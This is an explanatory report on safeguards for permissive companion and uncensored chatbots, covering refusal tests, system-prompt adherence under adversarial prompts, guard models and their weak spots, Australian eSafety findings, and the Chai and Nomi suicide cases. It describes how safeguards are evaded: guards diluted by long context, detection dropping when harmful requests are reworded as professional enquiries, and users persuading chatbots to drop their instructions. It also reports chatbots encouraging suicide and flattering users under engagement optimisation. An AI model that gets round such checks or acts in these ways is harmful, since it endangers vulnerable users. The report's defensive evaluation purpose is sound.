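The tests should use the exact files, template and system prompt that the product will use, and the same requests before and after the change. Some requests should be ones the content policy forbids, including a few that give a professional-sounding reason. Others should be ones the policy allows, because even an uncensored model may refuse things its developer wants to permit.

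Graders need to read the whole reply, along with any reasoning that the app displays or stores. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, scored refusals and harmful content separately when it tested 17 open-source models, which is a sensible way to catch replies that hedge but still comply. If another model does the grading, the developer should also grade a sample by hand and compare the results, because Llama 3.3 did so badly in Sokhansanj's check.

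A test of 50 forbidden requests is enough to reveal a collapse in refusals but could easily miss a small decline. If a model refuses all 50, its true compliance rate on similar requests could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. If it refuses all 300 in a larger test, the upper limit falls to 1%.

The developer also needs to compare the old and new versions on users' ordinary questions, checking for changes in how confident and optimistic the answers are and how often they express uncertainty. For a companion or health chatbot, these changes could matter about as much as changes in refusals, so the same round of tests should cover both.

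If the product has a guard model, the developer should first run the tests with it switched off. Otherwise, the guard model may block the forbidden requests and hide that the chatbot's own model no longer refuses them.

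## What can a host put around the model, and how well does it work?

Most safeguards that a host or developer adds don't depend on the model being trained to refuse, so they can work as well with an uncensored model as with an unmodified one. The exception is the system prompt, which works only if the model follows it.

### System prompts

A system prompt is cheap and causes almost no delay. It adds perhaps a few hundred tokens to each request. At $0.20 per million tokens, the price OpenRouter listed for text sent to the Venice Edition, a 500-token prompt costs about $100 per million messages.

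OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025) reports how reliably the company's gpt-oss models follow a system prompt when the user pushes against it. In one test, the system prompt barred the model from saying "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to make the model say it anyway. The larger model followed the system prompt 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%. In another test, both models kept a password secret about 95% of the time or more.

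These were deliberate attempts to trick the models, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer failures. But "never say this phrase" is a much clearer rule than "keep violence tasteful", which may be harder for a model to follow.

Fine-tuning can make a model less reliable at following its system prompt. After OpenAI trained the same two models further to classify content, their scores on the "access granted" test fell to 73% and 51%. Developers who repeat their tests after fine-tuning should therefore also check that the model still follows its system prompt.

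A system prompt also doesn't record when the model breaks a rule, so the developer learns of it only from a user's complaint or another safeguard.

### Guard models on input and output

A guard model that checks user input can stop a request before the host uses any computing power on a reply, but it can't check the reply itself. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into instructions for making a poison after several paragraphs.

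Most output guards classify a reply after it is finished. If the chatbot displays text word by word, the user has already read the reply by then. The host can hold the reply back until the check is complete, but then the user has to wait.

A streaming guard scores the reply while the model is still writing it. After each token, HaloGuard 2.0 estimates the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It flags the reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold is meant to catch very short harmful answers, and the lower one replies that gradually become harmful. On a single data-centre chip handling 64 replies at once, the check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, or about a fifth of a second for a 500-token reply.

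An early version of the HaloGuard 2.0 guard could score well by classifying the user's question and ignoring the reply, because nearly all the harmful replies in its training data were harmful from the first word. When Lenin and colleagues paired the same question with a safe and an unsafe reply, the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Further training on about 106,000 corrective examples cut its false alarms by 38%.

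A guard with this fault would block a refusal, or a helpful warning, just because the user had asked about something dangerous. An operator can check for it by sending the guard a forbidden question twice, once with a refusal and once with an answer that complies.

### What the comparative tests found

A guard's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts it flags. Operators can often catch more harmful texts by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as safe (the loose setting) or unsafe (the strict setting). *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a guard that returns a confidence score with each verdict, so an operator could set the cut-off anywhere.

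Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) compared 15 guard set-ups in *LongGuard*, including some that used the same model at two settings. They surrounded each harmful or harmless sample, drawn from 17 public benchmarks, with neutral Wikipedia text to reach a chosen length. The table shows seven of the set-ups, including gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that can apply an operator's own written policy.

| Guard model | Detection, 250 words | False alarms, 250 words | Detection, 32,000 words |
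|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 33% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88% | 15% | 33% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 16% | under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 19% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 57% | 4% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 7% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 4% | 0% |

No guard in the table catches more than 60% of harmful short texts while keeping its false-alarm rate below 15%. Across all 15 set-ups, detection fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. Part of WildGuard's sharp drop in detection came from replies that the software couldn't parse as a verdict, but most guards labelled the harmful texts safe.

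Detection fell mainly because the filler diluted the harmful passage. When Chen and colleagues filled the long texts with copies of that passage instead of Wikipedia text, detection fell by only 18 points. They also tried real chatbot conversations as filler, which are closer to what a role-play app would send to a guard. The average detection rate of six guards then fell from 69% at 250 words to 44% at 2,000 words, a length that a role-play session could easily reach in an evening.

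A host can avoid the dilution by checking only the latest exchange, but the guard can't detect slow escalation across a conversation. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole text if the guard flags any piece. On the chat filler, this raised the average F1 score from 47 to 71. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a guard catches most harmful texts and most of its flags are correct.) Splitting takes more computing power, and each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If each piece had a 1% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, a harmless text of 20 pieces would have an 18% chance of being flagged.

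Results also depend heavily on the test. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, found that the ShieldGemma models blocked far too much safe content, whereas the ShieldGemma in the table above rarely flags anything. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 98.6% of 1,100 high-risk medical queries and wrongly blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. But *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model flagged about 45% of harmful texts and about 45% of harmless ones, which is no better than chance. An operator who chose it because of the medical result could find that it works far worse on other text.

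*BabelSafe* covers 13 language settings, including English, and takes its rules from regional AI regulations. On plainly worded requests that broke a rule, Llama Guard 4 caught 30%, the largest Qwen3Guard 44%, and gpt-oss-safeguard 94%. However, gpt-oss-safeguard also flagged 27% of the harmless requests. When Zhao and colleagues reworded the harmful requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, detection fell to 16% for Llama Guard 4, 4% for Qwen3Guard, and 72% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

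These figures probably overstate how poorly guards perform in other languages. gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each request, while Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard applied their own categories, which may not cover what a regulation forbids. Human annotators also disagreed with the test's labels nearly a fifth of the time, so some of the misses are debatable.

Other multilingual tests gave better results. *PGuard* (2026) tested guards in 17 languages and reports best F1 scores of 87 for requests and 79 for replies, from two different guards. False alarms are still a problem. By one measure in *Exstill* (2026), which used 72,229 test items in six languages, gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of harmless content, while the paper's own guard flagged 9.8%. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but an operator with many users in one of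 them should test it in that language.

### Blocking only a few categories

An operator with a permissive policy doesn't have to act on everything a guard flags. Llama Guard, for example, has separate categories for sexual content and child sexual exploitation. A role-play app can ignore flags for sexual content, block child sexual exploitation, and show a helpline number when the guard flags self-harm. Ignoring a flag saves no computing power, because the guard runs the same check whether or not the app acts on the result.

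A permissive content policy makes it much more important that the guard chooses the right category. If a guard mislabels a sexual scene involving a child as ordinary sexual content, an operator who forbids all sexual content still blocks it, but one who permits adult sexual content lets it through.

Guards are worse at naming the category of harm than at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on 857 excerpts from simulated conversations with AI companions, using 13 categories of harm. With a policy that described the categories, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 59 for separating safe replies from unsafe ones, and an average of 37 when it also had to name the category. Llama Guard 3 scored 26 and 20.

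Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored zero on detecting manipulation and controlling behaviour, which matter a lot in a companion app. A guard that Liao and colleagues trained for the purpose scored 46 and 78 respectively, but its training data came from the same simulation as the test, with labels from another AI model.

Fiction makes all of this harder because some moderation categories cover what a text depicts. OpenAI's violence category, as summarised in *Beyond Her* (2026), covers content depicting violence, injury or death, which includes most crime novels. Keyword lists also flag ordinary fiction, and they miss harmful content as well. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) verified that Character.AI had a basic keyword filter for new characters, yet found a character described as a paedophile.

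The useful test for dangerous instructions is whether the text would help someone carry them out. A character in a thriller can build a bomb without the reader learning how, but if the character recites a working method, the reader can use it. Lenin and colleagues identify this kind of practical detail, along with intent, as the difference between harmful and harmless replies that use the same vocabulary.

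That question doesn't help with sexual content involving minors, because the operator forbids the depiction itself. The guard has to determine the characters' ages. The user may have mentioned an age hundreds of messages earlier, or only hinted at it by setting the scene in a school.

Even a carefully written rule about fiction leaves a lot to judgement. One rule in *RoleFUZZER* (2026) allows a horror character to convey menace through implication, threat and consequence. Under this rule, anatomical or sensory detail of torture is a clear breach, and drifting towards such detail is a partial one. Two human readers could easily disagree about how to classify a given sentence, and an operator who permits graphic horror would need a different rule.

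### Classifiers that read the operator's policy

Most guard models learn from thousands of labelled examples and never process a written policy, so changing what they prohibit means retraining them. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the operator's policy and a text as input, and reasons about how the policy applies to the text before classifying it. The operator can edit the policy and use the new version immediately.

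This suits a permissive operator, who can list a few prohibitions and leave out everything else, but the filter is only as complete as the list. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another guard of this type, notes that the guard may label risks safe if the active policy doesn't cover them.

Reasoning takes time and computing power, and *LPG* (2026) describes the resulting conflict between checking every rule properly and answering quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model.

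Models have particular trouble with long policies that contain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule broken in each of 1,000 conversations, using policies that averaged about 20 rules. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the full list right in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% when some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, got 54.0% and 35.3% right.

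This is a harsh standard, since a typical conversation broke about six rules and a host needs to find only one violation to block it. A second version of the test gave a more useful result. When the models judged one rule at a time, with the related rules already set out for them, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got 42.3% of the difficult lists exactly right. So an operator would do well to write a few short rules with no exceptions and check each one separately. Three rules would require three checks per message, but with 20 rules the cost could become prohibitive.

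Zhang and colleagues also found that models often matched a keyword regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. In role-play, where the chatbot may be speaking as a villain, this could cause many false alarms.

OpenAI limits the computing power its own internal version uses by having small, fast classifiers select the content that needs a closer look. The slower model reviews only that content, sometimes after the reply has started to reach the user. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of the company's recent launches.

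### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

To see why a fast filter needs a slower check behind it, suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are severe, such as requests for sexual content involving children. The fast filter catches 90% of the severe messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The slower check looks only at flagged messages and keeps the flag on 90% of the severe ones and 2% of the false alarms.

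| Stage | Severe messages | Other messages | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 999,900 | n/a |
| Flags from the fast filter | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flags left after the slower check | 81 | about 200 | 29% |

More than 99% of the fast filter's flags are wrong, despite its apparent accuracy, because severe messages are so rare. If the same filter targeted a rule that 1% of all messages broke, nearly half of its flags would be right.

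**Automatic blocking.** If the service has 20,000 users who each send 50 messages a day, and false alarms are random, acting on the fast filter alone would block at least one harmless message a day from about 40% of users. Adding the slower check would reduce that share to about 1%. In practice, false alarms would mostly affect people who write about dark subjects, whom a permissive service is trying to attract.

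Blocking a message after both checks is tolerable because a user whose message is wrongly blocked can rephrase it. Suspending accounts automatically is much harder to defend because about 70% of the flags that remain after both checks are wrong.

**Human review.** At two minutes each, reviewing every message the fast filter flags would take about 336 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the messages still flagged after the slower check would take a little over nine hours a day. A small company can't employ 42 reviewers but might manage one or two, provided it keeps the flagged messages for them to read.

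The drawback is that 19 of the 100 severe messages get through, ten of which never reach the slower check. The operator could make the fast filter more sensitive. If the filter caught 98% of severe messages with a 5% false-alarm rate, the two checks together would find 88 severe messages instead of 81, but would leave about 1,000 false alarms for the reviewers. Finding the seven additional severe messages would require about three more reviewers.

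The assumed 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic but not absurd. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly rejected 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals (2.2%), and 11 of another 805 (1.4%). The smallest Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 7.4% on clinical questions, and at that rate the fast filter would produce 74,000 false alarms a day.

The assumed 2% has to hold for messages the fast filter has already wrongly flagged, and a slower model with similar training data might well make the same mistakes. An operator should measure this figure on the fast filter's actual false alarms.

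### Crisis messages

A false alarm does much less harm if the chatbot responds with information instead of a block. A crisis message is a short text, usually with a helpline number, that appears when a classifier detects signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The software can show the message beside the conversation or in place of the model's reply, or it can instruct the model to drop the role-play and respond supportively. If a guard model is already running, adding the message costs almost nothing, though someone has to keep the numbers correct for each country.

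Replacing a chatbot's reply with a refusal can make things worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tested a Llama 3.1 chatbot that already gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of high-risk medical queries. Adding the smallest Llama Guard 3 cut that rate to nearly zero, but the chatbot's score for safe and helpful answers fell from 96.2 to 1.3 because the guard blocked nearly everything. Someone asking about an overdose would have got a refusal instead of advice to seek help.

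Showing a helpline number beside the conversation avoids this, and an operator can show it often. But the number doesn't stop the model from giving a dangerous answer, as 404 Media's test of a Dolphin model showed. A service therefore also needs an output guard for self-harm, but in *CompanionSafe*, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of only 27 for recognising harmful replies on this subject, and Llama Guard 3 had 15.

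Role-play can lead to both false alarms and missed crises, because a user may be writing a suicidal character or speaking about themselves through one. The horror role-play rules in *RoleFUZZER* deal with a related problem by requiring the character to tone down the scene, pause or stop when the player gives an explicit safety signal. Saying "okay" and carrying on at the same intensity doesn't satisfy the rule. The rule helps users who say clearly that they want to stop, but a person in crisis may not say so.

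### Age assurance

Age assurance applies to the person, not the text, and usually happens once per account. A ticked box costs nothing and stops only children who are honest. Stronger methods ask for evidence:

- Facial age estimation uses a selfie. The estimate can be wrong by several years, so a service for over-18s may require an estimated age of, say, 21 or 25, and ask anyone below that for a document.
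- A document check compares an identity card or passport with a selfie. It is more accurate, but excludes adults who have no document or won't share it.
- A payment-card check relies on the card issuer's own rules about age, which differ between countries and types of card.
- Behavioural estimation infers age from how someone uses the account. Most users never notice it, but the service has to analyse their activity, and perhaps their conversations.

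Raising the threshold for facial age estimation stops more children but sends more adults to the document check, the same trade-off as making a filter more sensitive. An outside company can carry out the check and tell the chatbot's operator only whether the user is old enough, which limits how much personal data the operator holds. These companies typically charge for each check, but adults who leave rather than identify themselves may cost the operator more, especially if it advertises privacy.

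None of these methods can identify who is typing after the check. A child who borrows a parent's unlocked phone can use the parent's account, and only behavioural estimation has any chance of detecting this.

### Limits on accounts and request rates

A rate limit rejects or delays requests from an account, access key or internet address once they exceed a set number. It needs hardly any computing power and does not delay users who stay below it. It is useful against automated abuse, such as producing spam in bulk or sending thousands of variations of a request to find one the filters miss.

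A rate limit applies regardless of what a message contains, so a single severe request gets through as easily as a harmless one. A tight limit can also block users it isn't meant to stop, such as enthusiastic role-players, who send a lot of messages.

When a host sells access to developers, all of an app's users may reach it through a single access key. Unless the developer passes on an identifier for each user, the host can't slow down or suspend one abusive person without doing the same to the whole app. Suspension also works less well when it is easy to open another account. Requiring a new payment card makes it harder for a suspended person to return than requiring a new email address.

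A host can also count how often the filters flag each account. In the example above, a user who sends 50 harmless messages a day would trigger the fast filter about once every two days, so ten flags in one day would be very unlikely by chance. But someone writing a horror novel might trigger it that often every day, so a person should read some of the messages before the host closes the account.

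## What safeguards do companion chatbots have in practice?

Outsiders can rarely tell which safeguards a service has switched on. For companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character over weeks or months, the best official evidence is *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026 by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to the companies behind Chai, Nomi, Chub AI and Character.AI, asking how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September. It could seek penalties of up to A$825,000 a day from a company that didn't answer. Chai and Chub AI let users switch adult material on, and Nomi let them set a character's preferences and boundaries. Character.AI filtered adult material.

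eSafety did not test the safeguards the companies described. The companies had good reason to describe them favourably and nothing to gain by inventing gaps, so the gaps they admitted are more reliable evidence than the protections they claimed.

### What the companies answered

The table covers safeguards during the three months. Percentages are shares of the models each company used. The questions did not apply to some models, such as those that only turn text into speech. "Exploitation material" means child sexual exploitation material, which in Australia includes text and AI-generated images.

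| Safeguard | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | App-store rating or user's own word; no action against users found to be under age | App-store rating or user's own word; banned or suspended users found to be under age | Same as Nomi | Same as Nomi, plus a separate version for under-18s |
| Sexual content | User could switch it on or off | User could shape the character; main in-house model had no filter for it | User could switch it on or off; no detection | Filtered, more strictly for under-18s |
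| Requests for new exploitation material | Checked on 33% of models, unchecked on 22% | Checked on 67% | Keyword list on 56% | Checked on all |
| Replies containing it | Checked on all models it hosted, but not on one that a partner hosted | Checked on 50% | Not checked | Checked on all |
| Referral to help after a message about self-harm | None, according to eSafety; Chai says a substitute model gave resources | None | None; no detection either | Yes, if the message matched a list of terms |
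| Safety staff | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | None dedicated | 37 |

None of the four services had an age check that would have stopped a child who was willing to lie. Apple's age ratings, for example, only worked if a parent had turned on parental controls. The filters therefore had to protect children as well as adults. On the three permissive services, the filters had gaps.

eSafety withheld the number of models, but the percentages give a good idea of it. Nomi's figures are all multiples of one-sixth, and those of Chai and Chub AI are multiples of one-ninth, so the smallest numbers that fit are six, nine and nine. If those are right, Nomi left two models without a check for requests for exploitation material.

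The share of models without checks can also differ from the share of conversations without them. Nomi didn't check requests for self-harm or pornography on half its models, including its in-house model. If that model handled most chats, most of Nomi's chats had no such checks.

eSafety's figures for Nomi's checks on replies are inconsistent. In one place, eSafety reports that Nomi did not check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, and in another that it did check them on 17%. For pornography, the share of models left unchecked is either a third or two-thirds.

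Chub AI was the least protected service. It chose models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content instead of checking their replies. All its models were derivatives made by hobbyists or other outsiders, so relying on this belief was a poor substitute for testing them. Chub AI did have people attack some of its models to look for weaknesses (red-teaming), but it made no changes as a result during the three months.

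Chub AI reported the firmest response to the material it detected. It removed exploitation images, reported them to the authorities, warned the user that the conduct was criminal, and deleted the account. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for exploitation material, which eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Nomi nor Chai said that it reported such material to anyone. Character.AI reported known images to the US clearing house for such reports, but not users' requests for new material. Chub AI relied on a keyword list to detect new material, so its firm response helps little if that list detects few cases.

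### How much the answers leave open

A guard model can check every message and still miss most of what it should catch. eSafety asked companies for each tool's error rate. Chub AI had no figures, Nomi had stopped recording them, and Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured how many harmful texts its classifiers caught and how many of their flags were correct, but eSafety published no results.

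Character.AI's complete coverage is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. After a mother sued the company in October 2024 over her son's suicide, reporters found characters that romanticised self-harm and were open to minors, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. However, those findings predate the three months eSafety asked about, and the company has announced several safety updates since the lawsuit.

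User reports are also inconclusive. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports of exploitation material worldwide and 642 about self-harm, while Nomi confirmed two of each. But users had downloaded Character.AI about 425 times as often as Nomi, based on figures in Guo's *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, so Nomi's low numbers may reflect little more than its smaller user base.

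A private chat also has only one person who could report it, and that person may be the one asking for the forbidden material. All 47 reports that Chub AI confirmed came from trusted flaggers (organisations or individuals with recognised expertise) and were about drawings. Nomi didn't let users share their characters, so nobody else could come across a bad one and report it.

A small safety staff can read only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's conversations. Chai typically had two million conversations a day in 2023, according to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, a paper by its employees (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). If traffic was similar in 2025, and all 6.5 safety staff spent their whole working day reading conversations at two minutes each, they could have read fewer than one in a thousand. Some of these staff were engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on safety.

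### Recognising a user in crisis

eSafety asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, which classifies the mood of a text, to notice conversations taking a bad turn. None did. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it classified the user's intent instead. That is a reasonable objection, since a sad scene in a story may need no intervention and a person planning suicide may write quite calmly. But Chai gave no figures on how often its intent classifier is right.

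When Chai's classifier flagged a message about self-harm, a different model wrote the reply. Chai said this model offered resources and tried to calm the situation, but eSafety listed Chai among the services that did not direct users to help. The published answers don't explain the difference. Perhaps the model's replies were sympathetic but contained no helpline number. Anyone could check this by testing the app.

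Character.AI's list of terms is simple and quick, but it detects only the words on it. The lawsuit against the company alleges that a character urged a 14-year-old to "come home" to it. Character.AI argued that nobody had mentioned suicide in the final conversation. Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, told Guo that people don't have to use the word to be understood. A list of terms would probably miss such an exchange.

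Nomi had no separate mechanism for detecting distress in a chat. It told eSafety that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and responds with more empathy than a filter could. This may often be true, but under this approach nothing intervenes when the model misses distress or responds badly to it.

### What changed afterwards

Character.AI changed the most. It introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and closed its chat to under-18s. In themediabrain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand said that users everywhere must now pass an age check to chat. Children who gave their real age used to get a version with stricter filters. They now get no chat at all, so they have more reason to lie, and the accuracy of the check matters more. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reports that the Australian commissioner,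 Julie Inman Grant, credited the company with "important steps".

Since 8 March 2026, people in Australia can still download Chai but must subscribe before they can chat. A subscription will deter some children, but it isn't an age check, and a child who can use a parent's payment card can get past it. Chai also reported that it now redirects some harmful requests as they arrive and has improved its system for user reports.

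Nomi reported better detection of exploitation and self-harm material and, according to eSafety, promised "further age assurance functionality". It didn't say which method it would use.

Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, according to eSafety. The regulator presents this as a result of its dealings with the company, but it sent the notice two weeks after that date. Earlier contact with the regulator or the approach of new rules may have prompted the withdrawal. Chub AI had already begun blocking explicit characters for Australians in July, but the message it showed them suggested a way around the block.

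After these changes, Australia's parliament also passed a general duty of care for online services on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

### Which models the services use

eSafety asked for the name and version of every model but published only broad types. One type, the "community fine-tuned" model, is a derivative from a model hub, so it must come from open weights. The commercial types could be open or closed.

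Some underlying models have been identified in other ways. Futurism reports that Character.AI's chief executive said the company had moved away from building its own models and relied more than ever on open ones such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. The company released PipSqueak, one of its models built on open weights, to millions of users, according to Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*. The evidence on Chub AI is weaker. DreamGen, a rival service, tried two of Chub AI's subscription models and found them labelled as variants of Mistral and Mixtral, both from Mistral AI.

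| Service | Types of model, July to September 2025 | Named models |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | 44% in-house, 33% commercial fine-tuned, 22% commercial unmodified | GPT-J in 2023; later ones not disclosed |
| Nomi | 67% commercial unmodified, 17% in-house, 17% community fine-tuned | Not disclosed |
| Chub AI | All community fine-tuned; Chub AI trained 56% of them further | Variants of Mistral and Mixtral, from labels in the app |
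| Character.AI | 52% commercial fine-tuned, 33% in-house, 15% community fine-tuned | DeepSeek and Llama among others; full list not disclosed |

The term "in-house" can be misleading. Nomi told eSafety that it did no initial training on its in-house model, so it must have started from weights someone else had trained. It hasn't said whose, so outsiders can't look up how often the original model refused harmful requests or compare it with Nomi's version.

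Chai, Nomi and Character.AI also fine-tuned models on their users' conversations. All three said they screened these conversations, though Qi and colleagues' results suggest that screening may not preserve a model's refusals.

### The Chai case of 2023

Chai had faced questions about self-harm well before the Australian notice. In early 2023, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a character on the app. The press called him Pierre to protect his family.

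The conversations are fairly well documented because journalists read the copies saved on his devices. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) reports that Eliza almost always agreed with him, told him his wife and children were dead, and promised that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. In their last exchange, Eliza asked why he hadn't ended his life sooner.

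Eliza's role in Pierre's death is a matter of inference. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist he had occasionally seen agreed. Their view deserves weight because both knew him, but Pierre had also been deeply anxious about climate change for about two years and had cut himself off from his family. A year earlier, before he had used the chatbot, his wife had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the doctor on duty saw no need for treatment. La Libre cites no finding by a court or coroner, and the AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* uses the word "reportedly".

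His history makes it harder to say what Eliza contributed. It doesn't excuse the missing safeguards, which exist largely for people in his position.

Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI that Chai had fine-tuned, but early coverage also got this wrong. La Libre said Eliza used ChatGPT's technology, and the database lists a headline that blamed ChatGPT itself. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told reporters that blaming EleutherAI's model would be inaccurate because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work, according to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023). Few developers have accepted so plainly that a chatbot's behaviour came from their changes and not from the original weights.

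Chai had described this optimisation that same March in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had produced bland replies. They then trained a second model to predict whether a user would carry on after a given reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. For each message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, four in some of the tests, and the user saw only the one the second model scored highest.

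In live tests, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who returned rose by more than 30%. But the score didn't separate users who enjoyed the conversation from users who couldn't stop. It could easily have favoured a character that agreed with a user's fears. The paper doesn't show whether Pierre's conversations went through this system.

In De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), a journalist posing as a depressed user made a new character on Chai's app. The character tried a few times to cheer the user up and then encouraged suicide, and no crisis message appeared. Within days, Chai added text pointing to help whenever a user mentioned suicide. Vice then tried the app and still obtained suicide methods when it asked directly, so the added text did not reliably prevent dangerous replies. The substitute model Chai described in 2025 is a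 better design because it replaces those replies, but it can only work where Chai checks users' messages.

Companies may hesitate to add stronger filters for fear of losing users. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, April 2023) describes an experiment on this question. The researchers gave separate groups of new Chai users different versions of the chatbot and counted how many returned after 30 days. A version trained on replies that users had rewritten, including unsafe ones, kept 27.6% more users than the original GPT-J version. With a filter for unsafe messages added, it kept 34.5% more than the original.

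A version trained only on the safe rewrites gained just 20.6%, so one form of moderation helped while the other seemed to lose users. The paper gives no group sizes or margins of error, and chance could explain either difference. The experiment is some evidence that a filter need not drive users away, but the moderation categories listed leave out self-harm, so it doesn't cover the safeguard that mattered most in Pierre's case.

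Chai's safety framework followed in June and does not mention his death. It describes a sensible check, in which Chai ran new characters through thousands of old conversations and rejected those whose replies a classifier labelled unsafe. To measure progress, however, Lu and colleagues counted the share of words in users' conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe words. The share fell, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. Such a count misses encouragement in tender or ordinary language, and Eliza's promise of a life together in paradise might well have contained no word on the list.

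### Nomi's case against "censorship"

Nomi's developer, Glimpse AI, has argued openly against some restrictions on what its characters say. In January 2025, a Nomi character told Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who tests the limits of chatbots, to kill himself and gave him instructions. Nowatzki was not at risk, and he reported the conversation to the company. He asked it to make its characters stop whenever suicide came up, or at least to add a crisis line number to each reply. A support worker answered that the company took suicide awareness seriously but didn't want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts".

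A Nomi representative later wrote to Guo that blocking words and refusing every conversation about a sensitive subject have "severe consequences of their own", and that the company preferred to teach its model to listen and care about the user. The company blamed such failures on malicious users who manipulate the model.

This is partly right, since someone who confides in a companion about suicidal thoughts could be hurt if it suddenly refused to talk. But that is a reason to avoid crude blocking, and a chatbot can show a crisis number beside its reply without blocking the conversation. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots and mental health at MIT, pointed out that social networks and search engines already show such messages automatically.

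The explanation about malicious users is harder to accept. Nowatzki's first conversation followed a bizarre plot he had invented, so he tried again with another character on default settings. The new character recommended methods within six messages. He had also turned on a feature that lets characters write first, and the next day he found two unprompted messages encouraging him to go ahead.

Jain responded that what the company calls censorship is simply guardrails. Jonathan May, a University of Southern California researcher who has worked on empathetic chatbots, called it irresponsible to attribute a self to a model. Nomi's website advertised a companion "with memory and a soul". Filtering a character's thoughts sounds like silencing someone, if the character has thoughts. But a filter on software that produces text is a product decision like any other, and the company is responsible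 for the filters it leaves out.

Other tests found similar problems. Ciriello (2025), in *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks*, accepts that AI companions can relieve loneliness but wrote that years of researching them had not prepared him for his experience with Nomi. The failures are not limited to Nomi. A psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy in conversations with ten popular chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself (Psychiatric Times, 2025).

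After the three months that eSafety asked about, Nomi made a small concession to its critics by giving every character a hidden instruction to reject child sexual exploitation and the encouragement of self-harm. The instruction restricts what the characters say only as far as the model follows it.

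## How do users get round the safeguards?

An instruction like Nomi's stops working if a user persuades the model to ignore it. Persuasion is one of six main ways round a chatbot's safeguards. The user stays on the same service in three of them and leaves the app in the other three.

| Route | Safeguards it defeats | Safeguards it leaves working | Skill needed | Can the host notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
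| Persuading the chatbot in conversation | Built-in refusals, system prompt, sometimes filters | Age check, rate limits, log, suspension | Little for a simple pretext; more against a cautious model | Yes, from repeated refusals or flags |
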